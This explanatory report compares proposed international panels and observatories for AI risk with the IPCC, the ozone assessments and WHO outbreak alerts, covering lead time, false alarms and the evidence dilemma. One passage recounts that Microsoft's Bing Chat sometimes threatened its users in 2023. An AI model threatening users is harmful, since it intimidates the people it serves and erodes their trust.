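# International scientific panels and observatories for AI risk

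## What assessment, monitoring and warning each do

International scientific panels and observatories for AI risk let countries pool evidence about the dangers of artificial intelligence. On a panel, experts judge what existing research shows and how certain the findings are. An observatory is a permanent body whose staff collect comparable data on AI systems, their use and their failures, and look for trends. Two groups of experts already publish for an international readership. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The other is the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed several more.

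The members of such bodies have to reach some agreement before they publish. A text that experts from many countries have accepted is hard to dismiss, but it takes time to write, so it may come too late to serve as a warning.

Monitoring means collecting signals, such as incident reports, test results and usage figures. Assessment means judging what those signals and the related research show. Warning means telling someone who can still act that a specific danger is near or growing.

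Proposals often combine assessment, monitoring and warning. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, has a single mechanism for "risk early warning" that includes cross-border monitoring networks, information sharing and regular assessments of technical progress. Its models, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), do very different jobs. IPCC authors review published research, while IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. The word "monitoring" is also ambiguous, because it can mean checking whether developers obey agreed rules. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) kept that task separate. They imagined one commission that would build consensus on risks and another organisation that would set standards and perhaps police them.

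*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, distinguishes monitoring from assessment. It suggests institutions that would collect incident reports and usage data and turn them into triggers for review. Such a trigger would only start an assessment, whereas a trip wire would set off a response by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives three reasons against trip wires: the dangerous level of a capability is hard to specify in advance, experts dispute its significance while events unfold, and the right response depends on circumstances. So somebody has to judge a signal before it can become a warning.

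### From a signal to someone acting

The UN's office for disaster risk reduction has a standard definition of an *early warning system* with four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system may fail. The definition suits storms and floods, which public instruments can detect. With AI, the signal often arises inside a company, so disclosure needs to be a separate step. The process then has six steps: a signal arises, someone records it, the holder of the record discloses it, experts assess it, a body agrees on a statement and publishes it, and someone acts.

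Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it concerns. An invented case shows how the steps reduce it. During a company's own test, an AI agent (an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with tools and little human direction) breaks into a copy of a hospital records system. Criminals get hold of an equally able agent 120 days later and attack real hospitals.

| Step | What happens | Day | Days left before the attack |
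|---|---|---|---|
| A signal arises | The agent breaks into the test system | 0 | 120 |
| Someone records it | An engineer reads the logs | 5 | 115 |
| The company discloses it | Lawyers clear a report for release | 35 | 85 |
| Experts assess it | Outside testers reproduce the break-in | 60 | 60 |
| A body agrees and publishes | Panel members settle the wording of a warning | 100 | 20 |
| Someone acts | Hospitals finish repairing their software | 130 | 10 days too late |

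The warning in this story is correct and comes before the harm, but it fails because the hospitals need 30 days and have only 20. If the lawyers had taken 15 days instead of 30, or the panel had agreed in 25 days instead of 40, the repair would have been ready with five days to spare. Delay at any step shortens the lead time, and a panel controls only some of that delay. The panel's share depends on its consensus rules, which set how much agreement it needs to publish. Some bodies need governments to approve a text line by line, while others need only broad agreement among experts.

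Disclosure may never happen. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. The threats were public, but Microsoft patched the product and never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them, so outside researchers were left without an explanation.

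The last step can also fail. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a classic 1978 essay on why intelligence services fail to prevent surprise, attributes the major failures of attack warning mainly to the psychology of leaders, and secondarily to analysts missing relevant data. If this applies to AI, and it may only partly, a faster panel would solve only part of the problem.

### False alarms and misses

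Anyone who issues warnings has to decide how strong a signal must be before they issue one. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms, which are warnings of dangers that were not there. It also increases misses, which are dangers that came without a warning, because some weak signals come from real dangers. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

US tornado warnings provide a long record of the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting events early. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed warnings from 1986 to 2016. In 2012 the weather service shortened the default duration of a warning and, it seems from their data, began to give more weight to avoiding false alarms. False alarms then fell as a share of all warnings, but the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown also fell, from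 about 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–16. The average lead time of those warnings fell from 18.8 minutes, the mean for 1986 to 2011, to 15.6. A later evaluation by the research organisation IDA found that the pattern had continued. Since 2011 the service had met its goal for false alarms in nine of twelve years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about 25% to nearly 70%, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory, which separates the quality of a warning system from the threshold its operators choose. Moving the threshold reduces missed tornadoes or false alarms only by increasing the other, whereas better information can reduce both. An AI panel may therefore benefit more from access to evidence than from any change in how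 cautious its members are.

The trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms is worse when dangers are rare. Suppose a detector catches nine dangers in ten and gives a false alarm in one of every hundred weeks without danger. If a real danger comes once in a thousand weeks, there will be about eleven false alarms for every true one. Something similar happened in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, which used a threshold that gave equal weight to both kinds of error and produced many false positives before the mumps outbreak of 2004. The paper raises the concern that users would tire of the alerts. Adding more sources of data does not necessarily help. *Integrating Novel Data Streams to Support Biosurveillance in Commercial Livestock Production Systems* warns that monitoring several streams at once is likely to raise the absolute number of false alerts, and an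 observatory that tried to monitor everything could have the same problem.

Requiring agreement among many judges works partly like raising the threshold, since a claim that must satisfy more people needs more support. It can also improve the judgement itself if the judges know different things. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* reports a small software test in which several outbreak detectors voted. The combined methods were generally slightly slower than single detectors. When the researchers also counted accuracy, since a quick false alarm is worth little, the combined methods did about as well as the fastest single detector. Seeking agreement must delay a human panel more than it delays software, because experts have to read drafts and answer comments, but the test doesn't measure how much more.

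Until October 2007 the weather service officially counted a warning as a success even if it came when the tornado was already on the ground. Brooks and Correia point out that forecasters could therefore score perfectly without ever warning anyone in advance. Similarly, a panel's statement on an AI incident that has already happened cannot count as a warning of that incident, though it may be an excellent warning of the next one.

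### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to act, and waiting usually improves it, but by the time it is clear it may be too late. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the Safety Report that policymakers who act early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN Panel uses the same idea.

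In an earlier, blunter wording, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), waiting could "make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. If a new capability and the harm from it arrive close together, the chain above has hardly any lead time, however quickly everyone works.

Epidemiologists face the same dilemma. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* explains that early data on an outbreak are scarce and uncertain, that acting too early is expensive, and that delay reduces the chances of limiting the spread. The dilemma is awkward for AI partly because AI changes faster than the law. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

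People disagree about how much evidence governments should need before acting on AI risks. Casper and colleagues quote Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who hold that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that probabilities of catastrophe from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard leads policymakers to neglect risks that are hard to measure, risks that companies prefer not to discuss and risks with no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which by their account had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

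A single disaster chosen in hindsight doesn't settle the question, because many machines with clean records keep working. The argument about missing evidence is stronger. If companies withhold some of what they know, the lack of published harm is weak evidence of safety, and waiting for proof before acting rewards companies that stay quiet. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first regulations to produce evidence. This makes the disagreement smaller than the quotations suggest. Requiring test results is easy to reverse, so weak evidence can justify it, while banning a product is costly and needs much stronger evidence. A body that publishes warnings could likewise use different thresholds depending on what it asks people to do.

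### Why a shared body, and why it is hard to build

One reason to assess, monitor and warn of AI risks internationally is that AI and its harms cross borders. Developers in one country often sell general-purpose AI (AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks) in others, and it may cause harm in yet another. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even within a state's own borders, since people there can access foreign systems and be harmed by accidents and misuse abroad.

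Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the hardest to judge. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, though a few have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Governments without one must rely on others, and a shared assessment at least gives them a judgement over which the developer did not have the final say.

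The evidence, however, is concentrated in a few countries and companies. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and that private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Independent scientists cannot easily rebuild a leading model to check a claim, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The first sign of a new danger may therefore appear in a model that no outsider has seen.

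Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including security and intellectual property. Concentration also means that a handful of firms and two governments could open up most of the relevant evidence if they chose to, but an international body has no obvious way to make them. It must also cope with what Bengio and colleagues describe as protracted negotiations among countries with different priorities, which can use up lead time just as slow research can. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats the design of an assessment body as at least as much a political problem as a technical one. Such a body needs protection from firms and states that want it to play down risks, but its legitimacy comes from broad participation, which gives those same firms and states a chance to influence it.

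## The climate panel and the ozone assessments

The IPCC, the climate panel set up by the United Nations in 1988, handles this conflict by dividing the work between governments and scientists. Governments decide what a report will cover, unpaid scientists review the published research and write the text, and governments then approve the summary. Many people who want a scientific panel on AI name the IPCC as their model, so its timetable is as relevant as its prestige.

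### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013) begin with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline of the report. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with it and, if they do, settle the outline, schedule and budget.

The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers reducing emissions. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts as authors, and elected officers of the working group choose among them. The officers must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, normally including two or more authors from developing countries.

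The authors write a first draft, which other experts review, normally for eight weeks. A second draft then goes to experts and governments together for at least eight more weeks. The report also has an evidence cut-off, a date after which authors no longer add new findings. For the IPCC, a journal must have accepted a paper by that date. The cut-off prevents a situation where every new paper could reopen the text, but it also means that the report is already some months out of date when it appears.

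Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. These few dozen pages are the part of the report that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Authors attend so that no change goes beyond what the chapters support. According to the IPCC (2024), this process makes the statements as direct and clear as possible, and endorsement by governments underpins the report's authority. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's method as reasoned agreement without voting. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, and the cover has to state that nobody approved them in detail.

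The table gives the dates for Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment, the IPCC's most recent full cycle, and for the 2018 special report on global warming of 1.5°C. Most come from the IPCC's pages on both and from its *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021). The special report's review dates come from the timetable that governments adopted in October 2016.

| Step | Working Group I, sixth assessment | Special report on 1.5°C |
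|---|---|---|
| Governments decide to have a report | April 2016 | April 2016 |
| Scoping meeting | May 2017 | August 2016 |
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 | October 2016 |
| Officers select authors | Early 2018 | January 2017 |
| Experts review the first draft | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 31 July to 24 September 2017 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 1 January to 25 February 2018 |
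| Evidence cut-off | 31 January 2021 | 15 May 2018 |
| Governments comment on the final draft | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | 4 June to 29 July 2018 |
| Line-by-line approval | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | 1 to 6 October 2018 |
| Publication | 9 August 2021 | 8 October 2018 |

Working Group I took four years and three months from scoping to publication. Its 234 authors and review editors received about 78,000 comments on three drafts. The pandemic caused part of the delay.

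The approval session moved from April to July 2021, according to the IPCC's *Summary of the Changes to the AR6 Schedule* (2021). About 300 delegates took part, according to IISD's *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible* (2021). Line-by-line approval, the step critics of the IPCC complain about most, took eleven days, while writing and review took up most of the years spent on the report.

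The special report shows how quickly the IPCC can work when governments ask for something specific. The Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to write it in December 2015 (IPCC, 2016). Although the report had a narrower question and shorter gaps between drafts, it still came out almost three years after the invitation. Its evidence was under five months old at publication, compared with just over six months for Working Group I.

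### The dispute over the seventh cycle

Governments can agree on the wording of a summary in days, but since 2024 they have been unable to agree on a calendar for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed for the sixth session in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Some countries want all three working group reports out before the climate summit in late 2028 that concludes the global stocktake, a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want at least one report to come later.

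*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained at the end of the session. In the fastest, the reports come out in May, July and September 2028. In the slowest, the impacts report follows in April 2029 and the mitigation report in July 2029. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028. None of the four options would deliver the impacts or mitigation report by then, so the argument is about what ministers will have at the summit itself.

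Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries supported 2029 for those two reports, arguing that a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and governments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). In a letter that ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states saw another motive and criticised countries with "entrenched interests" against cutting emissions. Both accounts may be true. Small delegations do struggle with the workload, and some had to leave Addis Ababa before the session ended. But the capacity problem looks solvable, since Zambia, which shares it, thought that the reports could arrive in time if reviews did not overlap and poorer countries got more support.

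Governments met again online in early December 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they agreed on a budget for 2027, which kept the IPCC from running out of money at the end of the month, and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's announcement of the budget deal "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

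Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that, at an earlier session in Peru, the delegates of Antigua and Barbuda had pointed out that agreeing a timeline is usually a formality. A rule that gives every government a say over the text also lets a minority hold up the schedule, which can cause far longer delays than arguing over sentences.

### What "likely" means

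IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues gave the terms numbers in a 2010 guidance note for authors:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
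| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means at least 66%, so a finding with a probability of 95% also counts as "likely", though authors should pick the strongest term they can defend. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Authors can use it where they have no basis for a probability.

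The IPCC's statements on the cause of global warming show the scale in use. In 2001 the panel judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, and in 2007 it raised this to very likely. In 2013 it judged it extremely likely that humans had caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. A government that insisted on 95% before acting would have started twelve years after one that was satisfied with 66%. With the scale, each government can see which threshold it is using, though not whether that threshold is right.

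David Budescu and colleagues found in experiments published in 2009 that people read terms such as "very likely" as much weaker than their definitions, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Readers can also misunderstand a "likely range". If a report gives a likely range for future sea level, there may be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, and anyone building a sea wall cares mostly about the chance that it lies above the range.

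### Whether consensus understates danger

Critics have long suspected that a text which so many people must accept will be too mild. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, drawing on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes how governments of large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. But delegates can also push for stronger wording, and governments threatened by rising seas have good reason to do so. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, treats the approval session as a last chance to contain, control or "elevate" the meaning of what the scientists wrote.

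In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues looked for the cause among the scientists. They argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because they value restraint, scepticism and moderation. An alarming claim seems to violate all three, so scientists demand stronger evidence for it than for a reassuring one. Brysse and her colleagues reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations and found that several important changes had come faster or gone further than projected. They also acknowledged overestimates, which they thought were less frequent. Because they chose cases to explore an idea rather than sampling from all projections, their paper makes the bias plausible but does not show how common it is.

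Their case is strongest on ice sheets. In its 2007 report the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. This range left out any future rapid change in the flow of ice into the sea, so although its top was lower than the 0.88 metres in the 2001 report, that did not mean the danger had shrunk. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up, but computer models could not yet reproduce it. The 2007 report included ice flow at the rates of 1993 to 2003 and said that the published literature gave no basis for going further.

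The climate panel acknowledged the gap in its summary. It warned that faster ice flow could add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper end of the range if it grew in step with temperature, that larger values were possible, and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". But the table of numbers, which is what people repeat, included only what the experts could agree on, and the rest went into the surrounding text. The understatement came more from this omission than from softened claims.

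Temperature projections have a much better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020), compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, four of them from IPCC assessments, with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. A projection can also miss because it assumed the wrong greenhouse gas emissions, even if its physics is sound. When the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent. A well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues was too warm, mainly because it assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than the atmosphere ended up containing.

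These projections were not consistently too cool, as they would have been if scientists always leaned towards the less dramatic answer. But the study covers only average surface temperature, so it doesn't show whether the sea-level estimates were too low. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared both kinds of projection with observations. They found that warming had kept close to the IPCC's projections, while the sea had risen at about 3.2 millimetres a year, against a best estimate of 2. Since the same institution made both projections, with the same rules and much the same scientific culture, this suggests that the sea-level projections were too low because the physics of collapsing ice, unlike that of warming, was not well understood.

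The IPCC has also raised a false alarm. In 2007, Working Group II wrote that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, a claim based on sources outside the peer-reviewed literature. The IPCC withdrew it in 2010. The claim appeared in a chapter, and governments accept chapters without going through them line by line. This was only one error in thousands of pages, but it shows that the IPCC can err in either direction and that close checking by many people is useful.

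In its 2021 report, Working Group I again gave a likely range for sea-level rise, up to about one metre by 2100 with very high emissions. It also added a low-confidence figure, a rise approaching two metres, which it could not rule out because of uncertainty about ice sheets. Experts who cannot agree on how probable a disaster is can still agree that it is possible and say how large it would be. This approach takes no more agreement than the 2007 text did, and it includes a figure for the possible rise.

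### The ozone hole

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to it, break apart and release chlorine, which would slowly destroy ozone throughout the layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

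Two months later, on 16 May 1985, *Nature* published evidence of a much more urgent problem. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone at Halley, an Antarctic research station where staff had taken readings since the 1950s, had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure, to around 200 in 1984. No model had predicted such a loss. Farman had first suspected the instrument, and the team checked their readings against a new instrument and a second station. They sent their paper to the journal in December 1984.

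A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed its data flagged them as probable errors, and the NASA team was still examining them when the British paper came out. The team then used the data to show that the hole extended over the whole of Antarctica. The British station had less data, with one old-fashioned instrument and nearly thirty years of readings, but it published first because its staff knew the normal values and were prepared to believe a departure from them.

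Farman and his colleagues correctly blamed chlorine from CFCs, but their account of the chemistry was incomplete, and other scientists had rival explanations, such as a change in the winds. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 tested these explanations. In 1987, instruments on a research aircraft that flew into the hole showed that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the destructive reaction, rose. One of the clearest sets of readings dates from 16 September 1987, the same day that governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

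Six months later, on 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than a hundred scientists that NASA had organised, confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and announced that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000.

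So the monitoring station gave the specific warning 28 months before the treaty, and the panel that confirmed the cause added its authority afterwards. The hole's influence on the negotiators is less clear. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet explained it. They relied on the theory of 1974 and on a large international assessment, published in 1986, of what growing CFC emissions would do over several decades. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives that assessment much of the credit for the agreement. Even so, the delegates had read about the hole in the newspapers, and it probably had some effect on the mood of the talks.

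On either account, governments agreed to the first cuts before the experts had settled the cause of the hole, and deepened them once the experts had. This sequence offers one way out of the evidence dilemma, but conditions were favorable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the costs were small next to those of giving up coal and oil. The protocol also requires governments to review the science at least every four years. Scientists write the assessments for these reviews and agree on the summary among themselves, without line-by-line approval by governments, and governments have still tightened the treaty repeatedly. A scientific text can therefore gain authority without governments approving each sentence.

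### What outsiders could measure

Anyone with a suitable instrument could check much of the evidence on ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so an observer on the ground can work out how much is overhead without a CFC manufacturer's permission. Scientists could also test the British result with measurements from other stations, satellites and aircraft. Outsiders can measure CFCs in ordinary air too, which matters for enforcement. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions then fell again.

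Climate scientists have similar advantages for some questions. Observers on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have measured carbon dioxide since 1958, several independent groups compile global temperatures, and satellites have tracked sea level since the early 1990s. Hausfather and Rahmstorf could therefore compare the IPCC's projections with a record that the IPCC did not control. Measurements were less help in projecting the future of the ice sheets, because satellites can show how fast a glacier is moving but not when it will collapse. Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, which fill much of Working Group III's report, depend on economic models and on figures that governments supply.

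The abilities of an unreleased AI model leave nothing in the air for a distant station to pick up.

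## The World Health Organization's outbreak alerts

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, runs the most established international alert system, so it is a good benchmark for proposals to warn of dangers from AI. The system depends on outbreaks being hard to hide. Sick people go to doctors, doctors send samples to laboratories, and eventually a journalist or a neighbouring country hears about the outbreak.

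The rules for outbreak alerts are in the International Health Regulations (2005), which are legally binding on 197 states. Governments finished negotiating them after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and they took effect in 2007.

### What states have to report

Each state keeps an office, the National Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. When national officials learn of an urgent health event, they have 48 hours to assess it. If it might be an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. They ask four questions:

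- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Two yeses are enough. Smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza count automatically.

The criteria can be broad because answering yes to two questions only starts a review. The deadlines are strict, but they start only once someone has recognised that something is wrong, which can take months.

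WHO may also use unofficial sources, such as news reports or messages from doctors. Before acting on such a report, it must ask the state concerned to verify it, and the state must send a first reply and whatever public health information it has within 24 hours. If the state then refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other governments. A government that finds an imported case should also report it within 24 hours, so WHO doesn't depend entirely on the country where the outbreak began.

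In return, states get some confidentiality. WHO does not make a state's own notification generally available to other governments until, for example, the disease has spread across borders or the state cannot contain it.

### Who declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

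The Director-General first consults the affected state and normally also an Emergency Committee, made up of experts he or she picks for that event from a standing roster. At least one should be a nominee of the affected state. That state can present its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting to do so. If the state and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the committee gives its advice and the Director-General decides. All states receive the decision, the committee's views and temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

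The government with the most to lose from a WHO alert gets a hearing but no veto, whereas the climate panel's rules let a few governments hold up a text for years. Disagreement among the experts doesn't block an alert either. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although his committee had not reached a consensus. Because the committee advises and the Director-General decides, experts can disagree openly and everyone knows who is responsible for the decision. However, this also means that no emergency is declared unless the Director-General is willing to declare it.

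### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak begins or doctors first notice it | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| WHO publishes its first outbreak notice | 23 March 2014 | 5 January 2020 |
| Emergency Committee first meets | 6–7 August 2014 | 22–23 January 2020 |
| Director-General declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
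| Days from first notice to declaration | 138 | 25 |

Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it. Guinea then notified WHO, which published the news on 23 March 2014. At a press conference in April, WHO officials called the outbreak "unprecedented". Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency in August, when about 1,000 people had died. Staff of Doctors Without Borders had been warning about the outbreak for months before the declaration, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

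WHO's members asked for an outside review. In May 2015 the six reviewers said they still did not understand why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). In its final report two months later, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delays in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable" and listed poor data among the causes. Families hid cases, some national authorities at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and organisations counted cases differently and would not pool their figures.

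The other causes had little to do with data. Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings about the seriousness of the situation, but these either never reached senior leaders or made no impression on them. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the economic damage to the affected countries. It was also slower to raise the alarm over Ebola because critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over the 2009 swine flu, which turned out milder than many had feared.

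The reviewers did not estimate how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. They noted that the worst projections did not come true once governments understood the risk and sent resources, so earlier help would probably have saved many lives. But a declaration is only a request for help and does not guarantee that anyone will send it.

The early steps went much faster for COVID-19. On 30 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and WHO knew of the outbreak a day later. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of an outside review, describes three ways the news reached WHO, none of them a formal notification by the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO after seeing media reports, WHO's monitoring system picked up a machine translation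 of a Chinese news article, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan authorities.

WHO asked for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January, the day Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. On 5 January it alerted every government. It then warned that the disease might spread between people, though it reported no definitive evidence of this. Chinese experts confirmed on television on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

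The Emergency Committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, but he first travelled to China and reconvened the committee. He declared one on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, about eight days before the declaration.

The reviewers' larger complaint was that WHO had waited for proof. They argued that it could have told governments to assume the virus spread between people, because new respiratory viruses of this type often do. Such a rule would cause some false alarms, since some strains of bird flu occasionally infect people but rarely spread between them. The reviewers thought the Regulations themselves encourage waiting, because they require verification and confidentiality and emphasize what states should not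 do.

The longest delay came after the declaration. Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days later, using a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time. By then 114 countries had reported about 118,000 cases. Most governments had done little in between, and the panel called February 2020 a "lost month". The UK's COVID-19 inquiry used the same phrase about the British response in its second report, in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

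The panel says governments did not act because they did not grasp how serious the threat was and, while they were unsure, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Some had not understood that WHO had already issued its highest alert.

A few countries had acted before it did. According to the same panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), Thailand activated its emergency centre by 4 January, Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a ministerial task force on 22 January. Most of the early responders had been through SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease. They acted on press reports and the plain notice of 5 January, while many other governments ignored even the full alarm.

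The panel found far fewer deaths in countries that acted early. This finding comes from a comparison of 28 countries, chosen partly to include the best, worst and middling outcomes. Such a sample is useful for finding what successful countries had in common, but it is weaker evidence of how much of their success came from speed. Experience of SARS, for example, may have made a country both quicker to act and better at tracing contacts.

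### What governments changed

The Ebola reviewers had proposed a level of alert below a full emergency, to engage other countries earlier. WHO passed the idea to a review committee (WHO, 2015). When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" of this kind and added a level above the full emergency, the "pandemic emergency".

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set 19 September 2025 as the date when the changes took effect for most states. The amendments introduced the term "pandemic emergency" for an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four conditions. The first three are that it has spread widely, exceeds the capacity of health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth is that it requires rapid international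 action involving the whole of government. A high risk of each of the first three is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before any of the three has happened. The new term may clear up the confusion of February 2020, when governments seemed to be waiting for the word "pandemic".

Each state must now also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A new committee of all the states will oversee implementation, and it can advise and assist states but not punish them. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, although seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

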